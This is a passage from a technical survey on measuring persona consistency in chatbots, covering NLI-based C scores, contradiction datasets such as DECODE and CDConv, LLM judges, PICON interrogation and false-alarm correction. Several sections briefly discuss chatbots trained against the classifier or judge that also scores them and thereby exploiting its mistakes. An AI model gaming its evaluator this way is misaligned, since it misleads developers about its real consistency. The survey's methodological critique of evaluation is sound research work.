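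PAL's version of the C score also reverses the original formula's direction of inference, testing whether the persona sentence entails the reply rather than whether the reply entails the persona sentence. The reply "I have a dog named pedro, and he loves the beach" entails having a dog named Pedro, but the persona sentence doesn't entail the part about the beach. The classifier doesn't seem to apply the direction strictly, though. The paper gives a score of 1 to "I love florida. I have a dog named pedro", although the persona doesn't mention Florida.

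In Lee and colleagues' MoCoRP, a classifier labels each persona sentence during training as entailed by, neutral towards or contradicted by the human reply. The chatbot, built on the language model BART, learns to predict those labels from the persona and the conversation, before it has seen the reply. It uses its predictions when it writes. If the partner asks about pets, it should predict that the reply will entail "i have a dog" and be neutral towards the other persona sentences.

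MoCoRP's C score on ConvAI2 was 15.96, compared with 15.04 for BART. The gain is small but probably real, because every variant of the method scored between 15.86 and 16.06. On MPChat, a set of Reddit conversations, the C score rose only from 33.12 to 33.30. That gain could easily come from the choice of settings, because the score ranged from 31.58 to 33.30 depending on how much Dialogue NLI data the chatbot trained on.

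For large language models, one model writes a draft, the classifier labels the draft against each persona sentence, and a second model writes the final reply with those labels in its prompt. The labels made little difference to the C score in the best-trained versions:

| Model | Draft | Final reply |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B | 21.20 | 20.70 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.57 | 18.62 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 17.35 | 17.78 |

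The smallest model has the highest C score, although its final replies have less word overlap with the human replies than Mistral's do, and about as much as LLaMA's. Its C score may be higher just because it repeats its persona more.

These scores can't be averages of the original formula, because a reply can't score 15.96 against four or five persona sentences. They are probably averages per persona sentence, multiplied by 100. On that reading, Lee and colleagues' label counts give the human replies in the training data scores of 12.2 on ConvAI2 and 25.2 on MPChat, so the chatbots expressed their personas somewhat more than people did. If the scores were averages per reply, multiplied by 100, people would score 55 and 102, about three times as high as MoCoRP. The first reading fits better with GPT-4o's ratings of how well the ConvAI2 replies used the persona. On a scale from 0 to 1, it gave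 MoCoRP 0.49 and people 0.46.

### Why scores from different papers don't compare

The table gives C scores on the original scale, as an average per reply. The scores for Lee and colleagues assume the first reading and 4.5 sentences per persona, and cover only their ConvAI2 results.

| Source | Classifier's accuracy | Human replies | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 88.4% | 0.33 | −0.03 to 0.20 |
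| Hong and colleagues | 93.3% | not reported | 0.05 to 0.50 |
| Jun and Lee | 88.9% | not reported | 0.32 to 0.78 |
| *Persona-Aware Alignment Framework for Personalized Dialogue Generation* | 84.1% | not reported | 0.09 to 0.91 |
| Lee and colleagues | 92.4% | 0.55 (calculated) | 0.57 to 0.95 |

Human replies from Persona-Chat get a C score of 0.33 with one classifier and 0.55 with another. The two sets of replies come from different parts of the dataset, which may explain some of the difference, but the difference is larger than the meta-learning chatbot's gain of 0.13 over the one that reads its persona. A chatbot with a C score of 0.45 would look more consistent than people if compared with the first human score, but less consistent if compared with the second.

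Readers can't use the accuracies to correct the scores, because one classifier may find too many entailments while another with the same accuracy finds too few. The paper also doesn't name the test set for the 84.1%, so that figure may not refer to the same test as the other accuracies.

Some datasets have no suitable classifier. Shin and colleagues left out the C score for a dataset with long, descriptive personas because nobody had made NLI training data for it. Lee and colleagues computed the score for MPChat with a classifier trained on Dialogue NLI, which was built from Persona-Chat, although MPChat's Reddit conversations differ from those in Persona-Chat.

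Comparisons within one paper avoid most of these problems because the same classifier scores every system. To compare systems from different papers, a researcher would need to collect the systems' replies and rescore them all with one classifier, preferably along with human replies to the same conversations.

### Training with one classifier and testing with another

Even within one paper, a chatbot has an unfair advantage if it learned from the classifier that judges it. Song and colleagues rewarded their chatbot for each reply with

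$$R = \max_i E_i - \max_j C_j$$

where $E_i$ is the classifier's confidence that the reply entails persona sentence $i$, and $C_j$ is its confidence that the reply contradicts sentence $j$. A second reward encouraged replies that sounded human. They trained one version with a simple classifier and another with BERT, then had a third classifier, DIIN, judge both.

| Classifier used for the reward | Its accuracy | Entailing, according to DIIN | Contradicting, according to DIIN |
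|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| Simple network | 81.3% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| BERT | 89.1% | 19.1% | 5.6% |

As measured by DIIN, contradictions fell by about half with either reward. This suggests that the chatbot did more than exploit mistakes specific to the classifier used to reward it, though mistakes that both classifiers learned from Dialogue NLI could account for part of the drop.

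The researchers also checked DIIN against five human judges, using 150 pairs with each label. The judges' scores broadly followed DIIN's labels. More than half of the pairs that DIIN labelled as entailment got an average score of at least 2.5, on a scale where 2 is neutral and 4 is definite entailment. But the sample mixed replies from all the chatbots, so it doesn't show whether DIIN was as accurate for the rewarded chatbot as for the others. This matters because the classifier that Nie and colleagues tested agreed closely with people until it was used to choose the replies.

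MoCoRP is less exposed to this problem than a chatbot trained with rewards, even though the same classifier guides its training and scores its replies. It learns to predict the classifier's labels for human replies, and is not rewarded when its own replies get a high C score. It can still learn the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier wrongly labels some phrase as expressing a persona fact, MoCoRP may learn to use that phrase to express the fact, which would raise its C score.

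PAL uses the classifier less directly. Its developers used the C score on a validation set to decide when to stop training, which favours versions that this particular classifier scores highly. Their human ratings are a useful check, since the annotators also ranked PAL first among the Llama versions. Lee and colleagues have no such human check, but they could easily have scored MoCoRP's existing replies with a second classifier.

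## Where sentence-pair classifiers go wrong

The re-ranker, the C score and the entailment percentages all depend on a classifier that reads two sentences at a time. Welleck and colleagues assume that every contradiction lies within one pair of sentences, either two of the speaker's own messages or a message and a persona sentence, and they set aside relationships that take more than two sentences to express. Some contradictions don't fit this assumption, and some pairs that look contradictory are harmless in context. Even where the assumption holds, contradictions are so rare in conversation that a fairly accurate classifier can produce more false positives than true positives.

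### What a pair of sentences leaves out

Suppose a persona includes "my only sister is two years older than me" and "my sister just turned 30", and the chatbot says "i'm 35". Any two of these sentences can be true together, but all three can't, because the first two imply that the speaker is about 28. A sentence-pair classifier will miss this contradiction even if it labels every pair correctly.

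In other cases the missing information is the other speaker's question. *CDCONV* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a user asks a chatbot which animals it likes, and it answers "Dogs, cats". The user then asks which animals it dislikes, and it names cats. Without the questions, the first answer is only a list of two animals, so a classifier has little evidence of a contradiction. Leaving out the questions can also make consistent answers look contradictory. Asked whether it likes noodles, a chatbot says it loves rice. Asked again about noodles, it says "I dislike!" Without the questions, the second answer seems to be about rice.

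A statement can also stop being true during a conversation. In an example from *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026), a user is launching a coffee brand with a slogan about fuelling your day, and the assistant says it will attract young professionals who want an energetic start. The user then changes the slogan to one about relaxing, and the assistant describes people who want a calm morning. The two descriptions conflict as a pair, but the assistant has only followed the user's change. The order of the statements also matters. A chatbot in Zheng and colleagues' data says it has eaten breakfast and later says it hasn't yet, which is a contradiction. The same answers would be consistent in the reverse order.

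A classifier also has to work out whom a sentence is about. For *Profile Consistency Identification for Open-domain Dialogue Agents* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2020), annotators compared replies from the Chinese social network Weibo with short profiles. If the profile gives Beijing as the speaker's location, "I am in Seattle" contradicts it, but "She lives in Seattle" doesn't. A reply that says the speaker hopes to visit Beijing one day also contradicts the profile, even though it mentions the right city. Each of these examples fits in one sentence pair, but they are still hard to classify because sharing a word with the profile is poor evidence of agreeing with it.

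### DECODE

Nie and colleagues re-ranked BlenderBot's replies with a classifier trained on DECODE, a dataset they built for detecting contradictions in general conversation. Crowdworkers read part of a conversation between two people, added one or two messages so that the last one contradicted something said earlier, and marked the earlier messages involved. This produced 17,713 contradicting dialogues, and the researchers added an equal number of ordinary ones. Three more annotators checked some of the contradictions, and the 4,121 on which all three agreed went into the validation and test sets.

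Many of these contradictions have nothing to do with a persona. In one dialogue, a speaker hopes the partner will stay in touch with some old friends, and soon after advises the partner to forget about them.

People who contradict themselves on purpose may do it differently from chatbots, so Nie and colleagues also had workers talk to a range of chatbots and mark the contradictions. They told some workers to try to provoke contradictions. The resulting test set has 764 dialogues, half of which end with the chatbot contradicting itself. In one dialogue, a chatbot says it is a stay-at-home mom and later says it doesn't have any kids yet.

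The researchers compared two ways of giving a dialogue to a classifier. One joins all the earlier messages into a single text, with markers for the speakers, and asks whether the last message contradicts it. The other keeps the sentence-pair approach. It pairs the last message $u_n$ with each earlier message $u_i$ by the same speaker and takes the highest probability of contradiction:

$$\hat{y} = \max_{u_i \in S} f(u_i, u_n)$$

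where $S$ is the set of that speaker's earlier messages and $f$ is the classifier. If the result is above 0.5, the dialogue counts as contradictory. The table shows accuracy in percent for classifiers based on the language model RoBERTa. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Input | Human-written test | Human-bot test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECODE | Pairs | 93.19 | 84.69 |
| DECODE | Whole dialogue | 96.85 | 70.03 |
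| Dialogue NLI | Pairs | 76.54 | 75.26 |
| Dialogue NLI | Whole dialogue | 57.19 | 60.34 |
| Two general NLI datasets | Pairs | 77.40 | 73.17 |

When classifiers took sentence pairs as input, training them on DECODE instead of Dialogue NLI raised accuracy by about 17 points on the human-written test and 9 points on the human-bot test. The human-bot test is the fairer comparison, because the human-written test comes from the same workers and instructions as DECODE's training data. Training on Dialogue NLI did no better than training on the two general datasets on the human-written test, and its 2-point lead on the human-bot test amounts to 16 dialogues. Classifiers trained on Dialogue NLI score over 90% on its own checked test pairs, but that score is a poor guide to how well they catch a chatbot contradicting itself. Errors in Dialogue NLI's labels may be part of the reason, and so may its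 restriction to persona facts.

The whole-dialogue classifier did best on the human-written test but much worse on the human-bot test. To find out why, Nie and colleagues deleted the earlier messages that the last message contradicted, so the right answer became "no contradiction". The pair classifier got 78.4% of these altered dialogues right. The whole-dialogue classifier got only 34.4% right and still reported a contradiction in the rest. It had apparently learned to recognise the kind of message people write when asked to contradict themselves.

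Pairing worked better on real chatbots despite its assumption. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that pairing can't follow reasoning between speakers, for example when a pronoun refers to something the partner mentioned.

They also tested whether the pair classifier could compare chatbots. They averaged the classifier's contradiction scores for each type of chatbot and compared the average with the share of replies that people had marked as contradictory. The correlation was 0.81, which is good support for using the classifier to rank chatbots, but the scores could still be far too high for all of them.

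### Contradictions in Chinese conversations

Zheng and colleagues began by reading 200 conversations between people and two Chinese chatbots, EVA and PLATO. The conversations averaged about 30 turns and contained roughly one contradiction each. The researchers sorted most of the contradictions into three types:

- In 54% of cases, the reply contradicted the earlier conversation. One chatbot said it was in Beijing and then in Shanghai.
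- In 18%, the chatbot confused its role with the user's. A chatbot said it was in its third year of junior high school and asked "and you?" The user only said "Emm", and the chatbot answered its own question by saying it was older and in senior high school.
- In 16%, the reply contradicted itself. Asked whether it had children, a chatbot said "No, I only have a daughter."

The rest mostly got facts or the current time wrong.

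A method that compares the reply only with other sentences cannot detect a contradiction within the reply. Splitting the reply into clauses and comparing them with each other would help.

Natural contradictions are rare, so the researchers provoked more. They sent a chatbot a message, recorded its reply, generated a second message likely to cause a contradiction, and had annotators label the second reply. The most effective method was to ask whether the chatbot knew something the user had just said. For example, one user said that chrysanthemums bloom in autumn, and the chatbot agreed. When asked whether it knew which season they bloom in, it said it didn't. EVA contradicted the conversation 62% of the time when asked such questions, and PLATO 43% of the time.

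The finished dataset, CDConv, has 11,660 conversations, of which 4,351 end in a contradiction. The table shows how well classifiers based on a Chinese version of RoBERTa did with different inputs. F1 combines the share of contradictions that a classifier finds with the share of its contradiction predictions that are correct.

| Input | Accuracy, contradiction or not | F1, earlier conversation | F1, confused role | F1, within the reply |
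|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's two replies | 75.7% | 63.4 | 46.5 | 29.1 |
| The whole conversation | 78.6% | 70.9 | 43.3 | 28.8 |
| A separate classifier for each type | 80.4% | 71.0 | 48.1 | 33.0 |

Always answering "no contradiction" would give an accuracy of about 63%.

On CDConv, classifiers did better with the whole conversation than with only the sentence pair, which seems to conflict with the DECODE results. But CDConv's training and test conversations come from the same two chatbots and the same provocations, and on DECODE the whole conversation also worked better when training and test data had the same source. CDConv therefore doesn't show that the advantage would carry over to another chatbot. Some of the gain is probably real, though, because it appears when a reply contradicts the earlier conversation, where the user's questions matter most.

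In the third row, each classifier reads only the messages it needs. The classifier for confused roles reads the last three, since the user's first message may only make it less accurate. Even these classifiers missed contradictions that depend on general knowledge or arithmetic. One chatbot said it didn't like animals but liked dogs. Another said it worked two or three hours a day and later that its hours were 8:30 am to 6:30 pm.

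### Checking through questions and answers

*Q²* compares answers instead of whole sentences. For each name or noun phrase in a reply, a language model writes a question that the phrase answers. A second model looks for the answer to that question in the persona sentence. The question scores 0 if the persona sentence contains no answer, and 1 if the answer is identical to the phrase. Otherwise an NLI classifier compares the two, and the question scores 1 for entailment, 0 for contradiction, and a measure of shared words for neutral. The reply's score is the average over its questions.

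Take the persona sentence "my dog is called max":

| Reply | Question | Answer in the reply | Answer in the persona | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "my dog is called rex" | What is my dog called? | rex | max | 0 |
| "i work at a bank" | Where do I work? | a bank | none | 0 |

The first reply contradicts the persona and the second only adds to it, but both score 0. The researchers designed *Q²* for chatbots that answer from an encyclopedia, where an unsupported claim may well be invented, and they kept this rule when they tested *Q²* on Dialogue NLI. About half of human replies in Persona-Chat are neutral, so the rule makes *Q²* unsuitable for counting contradictions of a persona.

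Small talk also causes scoring errors. One chatbot said that purple was its favourite colour and that it lay between red and blue, the second of which matched its source. *Q²* generated the question "What is purple?", for which the reply gave the answer "my favorite color" and the source gave a different one, so it lowered the score of a correct reply. In a random sample of replies from encyclopedia chatbots, about 20% produced no usable question, in which case *Q²* falls back on an ordinary NLI classifier.

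### How well recent language models detect contradictions

A large language model can read the whole conversation without special training. Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, tested five models on 500 conversations, half of which contained a contradiction. In one method, the model answered directly from the conversation. In another, it broke the last reply into separate claims and checked each against a list of claims from earlier replies, with or without the conversation. "Found" is the percentage of contradictory replies that the model detected.

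| Model | Found, claims only | Found, claims and conversation | Found, asked directly | Accuracy, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15.2 | 86.4 | 86.8 | 89.4 |
| GPT-4o | 62.4 | 82.8 | 63.6 | 78.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.2 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 52.8 | 77.6 | 74.8 | 69.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 31.2 | 94.4 | 53.4 |

GPT-5 missed 85% of the contradictions when it was given only the claims, and 14% when it was also given the conversation. Lewis and colleagues give the example of an assistant whose brother lives out of town in one claim and in the city in another. There might be two brothers, so the claims don't strictly conflict, but the conversation makes clear there is only one. The gap is strong evidence against judging isolated sentences, even with a capable model. Removing the conversation may have hurt GPT-5's results more than GPT-4o's because GPT-5 applied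 the logic more strictly.

Llama found 94.4% of the contradictions when asked directly, but only because it called nearly everything a contradiction. Its accuracy was barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

The conversations come from *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems* (Sato, Akama and colleagues, 2024). Eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, answered follow-up questions about things their speaker had said, and three people judged each answer. The chatbots' contradictions were often less clear than human-written ones. When at least one judge saw a contradiction in a chatbot's answer, the other two agreed only 30.4% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the human-written contradictions in DECODE. In one conversation, a speaker who had a promising interview that day says it went well "because they called me back to set up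 an interview". This is a contradiction only if both mentions refer to the same interview.

Sato and colleagues labeled an answer contradictory if at least two of the three judges called it that, and non-contradictory only if all three found it consistent. The test therefore leaves out answers that only one judge objected to, which include many of the hardest cases. GPT-5's score of 89.4% would probably be lower with them included. But these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

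*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested open-weight models on chains of logical statements, some of which contained a contradiction. Five instruction-tuned models detected none of the contradictions, and two larger ones detected almost none. Models trained for reasoning did better but were still unreliable. The paper suggests that the instruction-tuned models were completing the chain rather than checking it for inconsistencies. Logic chains differ from chat, but a model that has to notice a contradiction while doing another task could fail in a similar way.

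Shil and Samui use a language model only to extract facts from each message, as triples similar to those in Dialogue NLI, and then compare the facts with a fixed set of rules. When a user revises a fact, as with the coffee slogan, the program leaves the old version out of the comparison. The language model also records whether a property can have several values at once, which Dialogue NLI's rules for professions don't allow for. But the program ignores "i" as a point of comparison, because the researchers class it with generic words such as "thing", which they think have no meaning to contradict. This would be a serious gap for checking personas, because under the published formulas the program would not compare "i am tall" with "i am short" unless the extraction step replaces "i" with a name.

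### Why most alarms can be false

The tests so far mostly contain similar numbers of contradictory and consistent dialogues, but real conversations don't. Suppose 2% of pairs are contradictions, and a classifier flags 90% of those (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 95% of the other pairs alone (its specificity). For 1,000 pairs, the expected results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
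| Contradiction | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No contradiction | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms (27%) are correct. Counting every alarm as a contradiction would give a contradiction rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate.

Checking a reply against a whole persona makes this worse, because each sentence is another chance for a false alarm. With five persona sentences and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is

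$$1 - 0.95^5 = 22.6\%$$

If its errors were independent, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 1% of pairs to keep the rate at 5% per reply. They aren't fully independent, since an oddly worded reply may confuse the classifier on several sentences at once. If errors always occurred together, it could wrongly flag 5% of pairs, so the true limit is between 1% and 5%.

Comparing each reply with all the chatbot's earlier replies makes false alarms more likely as the conversation goes on, because the number of comparisons grows. On the same assumptions, the chance of a false alarm is 37% for the tenth reply and 62% for the twentieth. A chatbot could therefore seem to become less consistent over time even if it doesn't.

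A false-alarm rate of 5% per pair may be too high an estimate for persona sentences in ordinary chat. The classifier used for MoCoRP flagged only 1.8% of all pairs of a persona sentence and a human reply, so its false-alarm rate on them can't be much higher than that. Most such pairs are about unrelated things, which makes them easy to classify.

But Nie and colleagues ran into the problem in practice. In their workers' conversations with chatbots, people had marked 381 of the 8,933 messages as contradictions. The best pair classifier found 74.28% of these, but only 23.94% of the messages it flagged were contradictions. It therefore flagged about 280 messages correctly and 900 wrongly. On the balanced test from the same conversations, its accuracy was 84.69%.

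Better models reduce the problem but don't remove it. GPT-5's results in the direct test imply that it wrongly flagged 20 of the 250 consistent replies, or 8%. If one reply in 30 is a contradiction, as in the conversations that Zheng and colleagues read, GPT-5 would find 29 of the roughly 33 contradictions in 1,000 replies and raise 77 false alarms. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, because every reply in that test answered a question about an earlier statement, and greetings and small talk should be easier to judge.

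False alarms also make improvements look smaller. If a developer halves a chatbot's true contradiction rate from 4% to 2%, the rate measured with the example classifier falls by only about a fifth, from 8.4% to 6.7%. The better chatbot still ranks first.

### Correcting the reported rate

If someone knows how often the classifier errs, they can work backwards from the reported rate to the true one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. They apply it to language models that grade answers, but it works for any classifier with two possible verdicts:

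$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the reported contradiction rate, $q_1$ the sensitivity, $q_0$ the specificity, and $\hat{\theta}$ the corrected rate. In the example, the corrected rate is $(0.067 + 0.95 - 1)/(0.95 + 0.90 - 1) = 0.017/0.85 = 2\%$, which is the true rate.

To estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$, people label a sample of pairs by hand, and the researcher counts how often the classifier agrees with them. The estimates are uncertain, and the corrected rate inherits that uncertainty. With $n$ pairs scored by the classifier, $m_1$ hand-labelled contradictions and $m_0$ hand-labelled pairs without one, its variance is approximately

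$$\frac{1}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}\left[\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + (1-\hat{\theta})^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat{\theta}^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

When contradictions are rare, $\hat{\theta}^2$ is tiny and the middle term is by far the largest, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the specificity. Most of the labelling should therefore go into pairs that aren't contradictions. Lee, Zeng and colleagues propose using a small pilot sample to decide how many pairs of each kind to label.

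For contradictions as rare as 2%, this correction can be a poor use of people's time. Suppose the classifier has scored 10,000 pairs and people can label 400 of them:

| What people label | Standard error of the estimated 2% |
|---|---|
| 200 contradictions and 200 other pairs, to correct the classifier | 1.8 points |
| 400 random pairs, without using the classifier | 0.7 points |
| 200 flagged and 200 unflagged pairs | 0.4 points |

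The correction does worse than ignoring the classifier. Moving almost all the labels to pairs without a contradiction would reduce the correction's standard error to about 1.3 points, which is still worse than ignoring the classifier.

The last row uses the classifier to choose which pairs people read. They read a sample of flagged pairs and a sample of unflagged pairs, and find that about 27% of the flagged pairs and about 0.2% of the unflagged pairs are contradictions. The classifier flags 6.7% of pairs, so the estimated contradiction rate is $0.067\times0.27 + 0.933\times0.002 = 2\%$. However, a sample of 200 unflagged pairs will usually contain no contradictions, which makes the estimate slightly too low.

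This method requires labelling new pairs for every chatbot, because the share of flagged pairs that are real contradictions depends on how often the chatbot contradicts itself. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend directly on that rate, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that measuring them once and reusing them for other chatbots needs justification, because a classifier may make more mistakes on one model's output than on another's.

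Suppose two chatbots both have a true contradiction rate of 2%, but the classifier wrongly flags 5% of the first chatbot's consistent pairs and 3% of the second's. The reported rates are 6.7% and 4.7%. If a researcher corrects both with the first chatbot's error rates, the first chatbot's rate becomes 2% and the second's falls slightly below zero, so the second chatbot seems never to contradict itself. This mistake could easily happen with a chatbot trained or re-ranked using the same classifier.

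## Language models as judges of persona consistency

Recent work replaces the sentence-pair classifier with an LLM judge, a large language model given written instructions, for example to decide whether a line contradicts the speaker's background. The chatbot writes its own replies in a conversation, usually with another model, instead of choosing from a fixed list of candidates, and the judge assesses those replies. This avoids several limits of the 31-candidate test, but the score then depends on the judge's accuracy and on how its instructions treat replies that neither support nor contradict the persona.

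### One judge, three measures

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai and colleagues study language models that play a person in conversation with another model. The person may be a chat partner, a student with a preferred way of learning, or a patient with a condition such as depression. In the chat task, each persona is a biography of several hundred words. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, assigns $J(x,y)$ a value of 1 if line $y$ is consistent with text $x$ and 0 if it isn't.

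Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of the speaker's lines $r_1,\dots,r_T$ that are consistent with the persona $P$:

$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

The judge reads the persona and a single line, without the rest of the conversation. It writes one sentence of reasoning and then answers yes or no.

Line-to-line consistency compares each line with the speaker's earlier ones:

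$$C_{\text{line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

A new line's score is the minimum over its comparisons with earlier lines, so a conflict with any of them makes the score 0. Comparing every pair among 30 lines would take 435 requests to the judge. Abdulhai and colleagues need only 29, because they show the judge the conversation so far and ask which earlier lines conflict with the new one. They don't show the judge the persona for this measure, so a chatbot that consistently presents a different identity gets a perfect score.

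Q&A consistency works like a quiz. The judge writes $K=5$ multiple-choice questions about the persona, with correct answers $a_k$. The chatbot answers them at each turn of the conversation, and the judge marks its answers $\hat a_{t,k}$:

$$C_{\text{Q\&A}} = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(a_k, \hat a_{t,k})$$

The paper describes $\hat a_{t,k}$ as an answer inferred from the conversation, but the published prompt also includes the chatbot's persona. The quiz therefore mainly tests whether the conversation has made the chatbot's answers depart from a persona that is still in its prompt.

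These are the scores for open-ended chat:

| Model | Prompt-to-line | Line-to-line | Q&A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.619 | 0.992 | 0.752 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.871 | 0.900 | 0.780 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.955 | 0.984 | 0.793 |

According to the judge, Llama contradicted its persona in 38% of its lines but contradicted itself in less than 1%. A classifier that compared the chatbot's lines only with each other would have missed nearly all the contradictions.

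The judge reads one line at a time, and its reasoning shows that it misses some contradictions that depend on earlier lines. One persona, Ethan, grew up in Wisconsin and works on sustainability for a brewery, but the chatbot says it comes from the Pacific Northwest and works for a search-and-rescue non-profit. The judge flags that line and the next one, about a cliff rescue, but passes the line in which the chatbot explains how it joined the non-profit. That line continues the false story, although it suits an environmentalist when read on its own.

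### How well the judge agreed with people

Thirty annotators rated excerpts from 1 to 6 for consistency, and Abdulhai and colleagues counted a rating of 4 or more as "consistent". In the paper's tables, the judge agreed with people on 80% of verdicts on average, while people agreed with each other on 73%. (The paper's running text gives 77% and 69%.)

This doesn't necessarily make the judge more reliable than a person. If the researchers compared it with the annotators' consensus, the judge had an advantage, because a consensus cancels out individual mistakes, while a comparison between two people is affected by the mistakes of both.

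The average also hides large differences. In open-ended chat, agreement was 75% for prompt-to-line consistency, 94% for line-to-line and 50% for Q&A. Nearly all lines are consistent with the earlier ones, so a judge that always answered "consistent" might almost match the 94%. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes the same effect in safety evaluation, where raw agreement looks high because most labels are "safe".

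Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, is only 0.47 for line-to-line consistency. For Q&A it is 0.504, slightly higher than the raw agreement of 0.496. Kappa can't exceed the raw agreement it is computed from, so the two Q&A numbers must come from different comparisons.

### Training on the judge's verdicts

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained Llama 8B with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, using prompt-to-line consistency as the reward, so that the model would produce more lines that the judge rated consistent. The score rose by 58.5% in open-ended chat, 20.6% in the student task and 37.6% in the patient task. If the first gain is relative to the 0.619 in the table, the trained chatbot reached about 0.98. PPO outperformed two other training methods, and the trained chatbot stayed consistent in longer conversations.

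Abdulhai and colleagues used the same measure for the reward and the main result, so it may exaggerate the gain, as Nie and colleagues' classifier did for re-ranking. Abdulhai and colleagues report that human ratings of ten dialogues support the gain, which is some reassurance, but ten dialogues are too few to show how much of the gain is real.

They also acknowledge that their measures treat identity as static and may penalise a justified change. It would be unrealistic for a simulated patient to cheer up after one kind remark, or to never respond to months of good advice.

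### Interrogation

*PICON* (Kim, Im et al., 2026) takes its method from a declassified CIA report on how the Hungarian secret police exposed false identities. Interrogators asked connected follow-up questions, confronted suspects with outside facts, and had them repeat their stories. In the automated version, GPT-5 generates the questions, GPT-5.1 extracts claims checkable by web search, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the transcript.

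A session starts with ten standard questions on topics such as year of birth, work and children, followed by 40 questions that build on the chatbot's answers. If the chatbot claims to be a full-time professor, the next question may be about the code of a course it taught last semester, and a later one about whether the post is full-time. Finally, GPT-5 repeats the ten opening questions.

Internal consistency combines two shares. $S_{\text{coop}}$ is the share of answers that have some substance, and $S_{\text{nc}}$ is the share that don't contradict anything the chatbot said before:

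$$IC = \frac{2\,S_{\text{coop}}\,S_{\text{nc}}}{S_{\text{coop}}+S_{\text{nc}}}$$

This is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two values. A chatbot with $S_{\text{nc}}=0.96$ and $S_{\text{coop}}=0.20$ gets 0.33, so a chatbot can't earn a high score by dodging questions.

External consistency is the harmonic mean of the share of turns that contain a checkable claim and the share of confirmed claims that the web search doesn't refute. One chatbot failed by naming a master's programme that a real business school doesn't offer. Retest consistency is the share of the ten opening questions that get the same answer the second time.

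The judge compares each answer with everything before it, so it can catch contradictions that appear only when three or more sentences are read together. One chatbot named its spouse, then said that a person of that name had died in 2004, and later said the marriage took place in 2018.

Kim, Im and colleagues interrogated 63 people and eight groups of persona chatbots, with ten personas per group. The table shows six of the groups. Character.ai is a commercial service, and the characters tested on it were public figures. "Consistent LLM" is the system from Abdulhai and colleagues, and OpenCharacter is another model trained to play characters. The other three groups are Gemini 3 Flash given written profiles.

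| | Substantive answers | No contradiction | Internal | External | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Character.ai | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| DeepPersona | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
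| OpenCharacter | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

No group of chatbots matched people on all three scores together. Five of the eight groups contradicted themselves less often than people did, but they scored lower on internal consistency because they answered fewer of the questions. The judge found a contradiction in 6% of people's answers. Some of these may be real slips of memory and others false alarms.

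People had a low external score because only about half of their turns contained anything to search for. Web searches refuted few of their claims, so the low score doesn't mean that they invented facts. The public figures on Character.ai scored higher because they made more checkable claims, although more of those claims were false. On the retest, people lost points for answers like "I already answered that."

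Researchers had trained Consistent LLM specifically for consistency. It rarely contradicted itself, but only a fifth of its answers had any substance, and it repeated just 14% of its opening answers even though they were still in its context. The training may have contributed to this, since the reward didn't penalise lines that lacked substance. But Kim, Im and colleagues did not interrogate Llama 8B before that training, and most of the other groups use a newer model, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the training mattered.

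PICON also leaves out much of what Entail@1 and Contradict@1 measure. The judge never reads the assigned persona, so a chatbot could ignore that persona and still get a high score for a stable invented identity. PICON also excludes preferences, because real people often hold seemingly conflicting ones. The Likes set, a third of the original ranking test, therefore has no counterpart in PICON.

### Replies that assert nothing

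A three-way classifier labels replies like "how are you?" as neutral. How a language model judge scores them depends on its instructions. Under prompt-to-line consistency, a reply that doesn't contradict the persona normally gets 1, the same as a reply that expresses it. In PICON, an evasive answer lowers the share of substantive answers.

Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, count neutral replies as inconsistent. They gave models personas such as a happy person or an economic left-winger, had them write essays, posts and chat replies in five separate runs, and used GPT-4o to label the trait that each text expressed. Their score is the entropy of the labels:

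$$H = -\frac{\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)}{\log n}$$

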